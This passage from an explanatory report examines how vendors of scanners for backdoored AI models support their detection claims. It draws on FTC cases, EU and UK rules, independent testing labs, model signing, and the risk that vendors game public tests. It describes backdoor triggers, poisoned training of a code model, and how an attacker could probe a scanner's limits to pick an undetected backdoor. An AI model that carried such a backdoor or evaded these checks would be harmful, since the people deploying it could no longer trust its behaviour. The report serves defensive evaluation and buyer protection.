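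The case against Workado is closer to backdoor detection. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the tool's model had learned to classify only academic writing, although customers mostly used it on marketing material. The tool was about 53% accurate on AI-generated text that wasn't academic. A backdoor scanner could have the same problem if its vendor tested it on backdoors that produce fixed replies but sold it as protection against every kind of payload.

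Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025, Workado must have reliable evidence for an accuracy claim whenever it makes one. It must also keep records of:

- its test methods and data, including the mix of classes
- the steps it took to keep training and test data apart
- its reasons for thinking the test data suit the product's expected use
- its statistical analysis, such as counts of each kind of error

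These records would supply much of the information for the one-page disclosure, but Workado doesn't have to publish them. The FTC's analysis described a duty to post a statement about the evidence online within a day of making a claim. Neither the final order nor the version proposed that April, the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), contains this duty, although both refer to such a provision by title. During the public comment period, two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish the tool's effectiveness on its website. The FTC declined, saying the order already dealt adequately with the alleged conduct. An order like this can therefore stop a vendor from making unsupported claims without requiring it to show buyers the evidence for its other claims.

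### Would the same reasoning apply to model scanners?

Companies that sell model scanners mostly sell to other businesses, but the FTC could still act against them. In 2026, Cox Media Group and two smaller firms agreed to pay $930,000 over an advertising service that supposedly listened to conversations through smart devices. Their customers were small businesses (PPC Land, 2026), and the FTC (2026) finalised the orders in August. An April 2025 order required accessiBe to pay $1 million over software that was supposed to make business websites accessible to disabled people (Mondaq). In December 2024, the FTC acted against IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software. Akin Gump's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices* says the company allegedly claimed one of the highest accuracy rates without evidence.

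A case against a scanner vendor would probably depend on the meaning of "backdoor". The vendor could argue that security professionals understand the word to include malicious code, which its product does find. But under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, a seller is responsible for a false meaning that reasonable buyers could take from a claim, even if another meaning is true. The vendor's argument would be weaker if the page making the claim also warned buyers about backdoored weights.

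The vendor would also need evidence for its claim when it first makes it. Making an objective claim without a reasonable basis can itself be deceptive, so the FTC wouldn't have to find a backdoor that the scanner had missed at a real company. A vendor with good unpublished tests could defend itself by producing them.

These cases are weaker precedents than they may appear. They ended in settlements, which bind only the companies involved, and none concerned a model scanner. The standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), though the law firm expects them to require information about a model's testing and training. Ferguson explains that the part of the law the FTC used against Evolv allows orders about future conduct but not refunds.

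The broader AI policy the FTC proposed in 2026 deals with a different problem. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) says it concerns developers who change their models' outputs to comply with state laws without clearly telling users.

### Rules and guidance in the EU and UK

An EU directive from 2006 protects businesses against misleading advertising. Courts or regulators can require an advertiser to prove a factual claim and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is insufficient. The UK has similar regulations for advertising to businesses, and its advertising code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. Like US law, these rules apply to the claims a vendor chooses to make and don't require it to disclose a set list of error rates.

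AI and cybersecurity laws leave the same gap. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against data and model poisoning where appropriate, but it sets no minimum detection rate for a scanner. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act classifies software that searches for malware as an "important" product, a category that could include file scanners. The Act's main duties, due to apply from December 2027, concern the security of the scanner itself.

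The UK's voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security, published in January 2025, encourages companies to use independent security testers. It also asks developers to publish cryptographic hashes, which let users check that a model's files haven't changed. These are sensible measures, but a company could follow both and still buy a scanner with unknown error rates.

Buyers can ask for more than the law requires. A company could attach the one-page disclosure to its purchase contract and have the vendor confirm that the entries are true. If the vendor had overstated its detection rate, the buyer would have a contractual claim that didn't depend on a regulator.

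### Independent tests and certification

Independent laboratories such as AV-Comparatives and AV-TEST already test competing anti-virus products on the same malicious files and count false alarms on harmless ones. Buyers can compare the results directly, which they can't do when each vendor chooses its own test.

A laboratory could test model file scanners in almost the same way, because researchers have already collected malicious model files from public repositories. Testing detectors for weight backdoors would be harder. Anti-virus laboratories get a steady supply of malware from real attacks, but hardly anyone has collected weight backdoors made by real attackers. The laboratory would have to plant its own, and its choice of triggers and payloads would affect every vendor's score.

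A useful test could still be much smaller than TrojAI, which trained 19,264 models. A laboratory could use 500 models, made up of 40 backdoored models for each of five kinds of backdoor and 300 clean fine-tuned models to measure false alarms. The cost wouldn't fall in proportion, because most of TrojAI's models were far smaller than today's language models, but vendors could share the cost and the laboratory could reuse many of the clean models.

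Reese and colleagues say organisations need an "AI Red Team" (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) or a certification body to test AI models before critical use. Such a body would judge models, whereas an anti-virus laboratory judges detection products. Testing the scanners first would help a certification body choose its tools. The body would also need people to look for backdoors that no scanner covers, and its certificates should come with the same disclosure as a scan, since a certified model could still have a backdoor that nobody found. Reese and colleagues also recommend checking where a model came from, filtering its inputs and continuing to monitor it.

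### What a signature proves

A certificate is of little use if the buyer can't tell whether the model they received is the one the laboratory tested. Model signing solves this problem. It works in three steps:

1. The supplier's software calculates a hash of each file, a short string of characters that changes if even one weight does.
2. It puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with the supplier's private key.
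3. The buyer's software recalculates the hashes and uses the supplier's public key to check the signature.

If someone has altered or replaced a listed file, the check fails. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a free tool for this in April 2025. The tool can also link a signature to an online identity, so a supplier doesn't have to protect a long-lived private key.

A valid signature proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are free of backdoors. The signature will still be valid if a supplier signs a code-writing model it trained on poisoned examples, or if an intruder edits the weights before an honest supplier signs them. Checking the signature would, however, expose the kind of edit Microsoft demonstrated in November 2026 if an attacker made it to a signed model in storage.

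Signatures also make scanning more useful. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises companies to compare a model's weights with those of its declared base model, and a signature helps an inspector confirm that the base model is genuine. A scanner vendor could also list the model's hashes in a signed report, so that buyers could check whether the result applied to the exact files they planned to run. If the model were later fine-tuned or converted, the hashes would no longer match, and buyers would know it needed a new scan.

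### Would disclosure help attackers?

A vendor might object that listing the backdoors its scanner can't find would help attackers choose which ones to use. That risk is real, because an attacker who learns that a product looks only for fixed triggers might use a topic as the trigger instead.

A serious attacker can often learn a scanner's limits from the product's documentation, or by running the scanner on models they have backdoored themselves. Few buyers have the skill or time to run such tests. Keeping the limits secret therefore hides them from buyers more than from attackers, and a buyer who doesn't know them may give a model too much access.

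A vendor can also describe its detector's limits without publishing everything about its method. The one-page disclosure doesn't require detection rules, exact thresholds or copies of the test models, all of which could save an attacker work. Bullwinkel and colleagues disclosed much more, including their thresholds and the 27 questions they used to test fixed replies. This helps other researchers check the scanner, but a commercial vendor could reasonably reveal less.

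### Would vendors game the tests?

Public tests can encourage vendors to improve their scores instead of their products. In 2015, three anti-virus laboratories withdrew that year's awards from the Chinese company Qihoo 360. They found that Qihoo had submitted versions that used another company's detection engine, which was switched off in the versions most of its customers had.

A vendor can also get an inflated score less openly, by testing many versions of a scanner on the same models and reporting the best result. Suppose it tests 20 versions on 40 backdoored models, and each version has a true detection rate of 80%. If their mistakes are independent, the best version will catch about 36 of the 40, instead of the expected 32, through luck. The vendor could then advertise a 90% detection rate that no version would maintain on new models.

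A laboratory can prevent much of this with sealed tests, in which it runs the scanner on secret models, as NIST did for TrojAI. It should also limit the number of attempts and keep a final set of models that it tests each scanner on only once. To avoid repeating the Qihoo case, it could buy the product anonymously and test the version that ordinary customers get. The vendor should not be able to edit the report, as Evolv allegedly did, or stop the laboratory from publishing a bad result.

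The laboratory could keep its test models secret while publishing how many there are, their sizes and the general kinds of backdoor they contain. It could then release the models once it had replaced them. The test should also include some kinds of backdoor that the laboratory hasn't announced, so that vendors can't prepare only for the expected ones.
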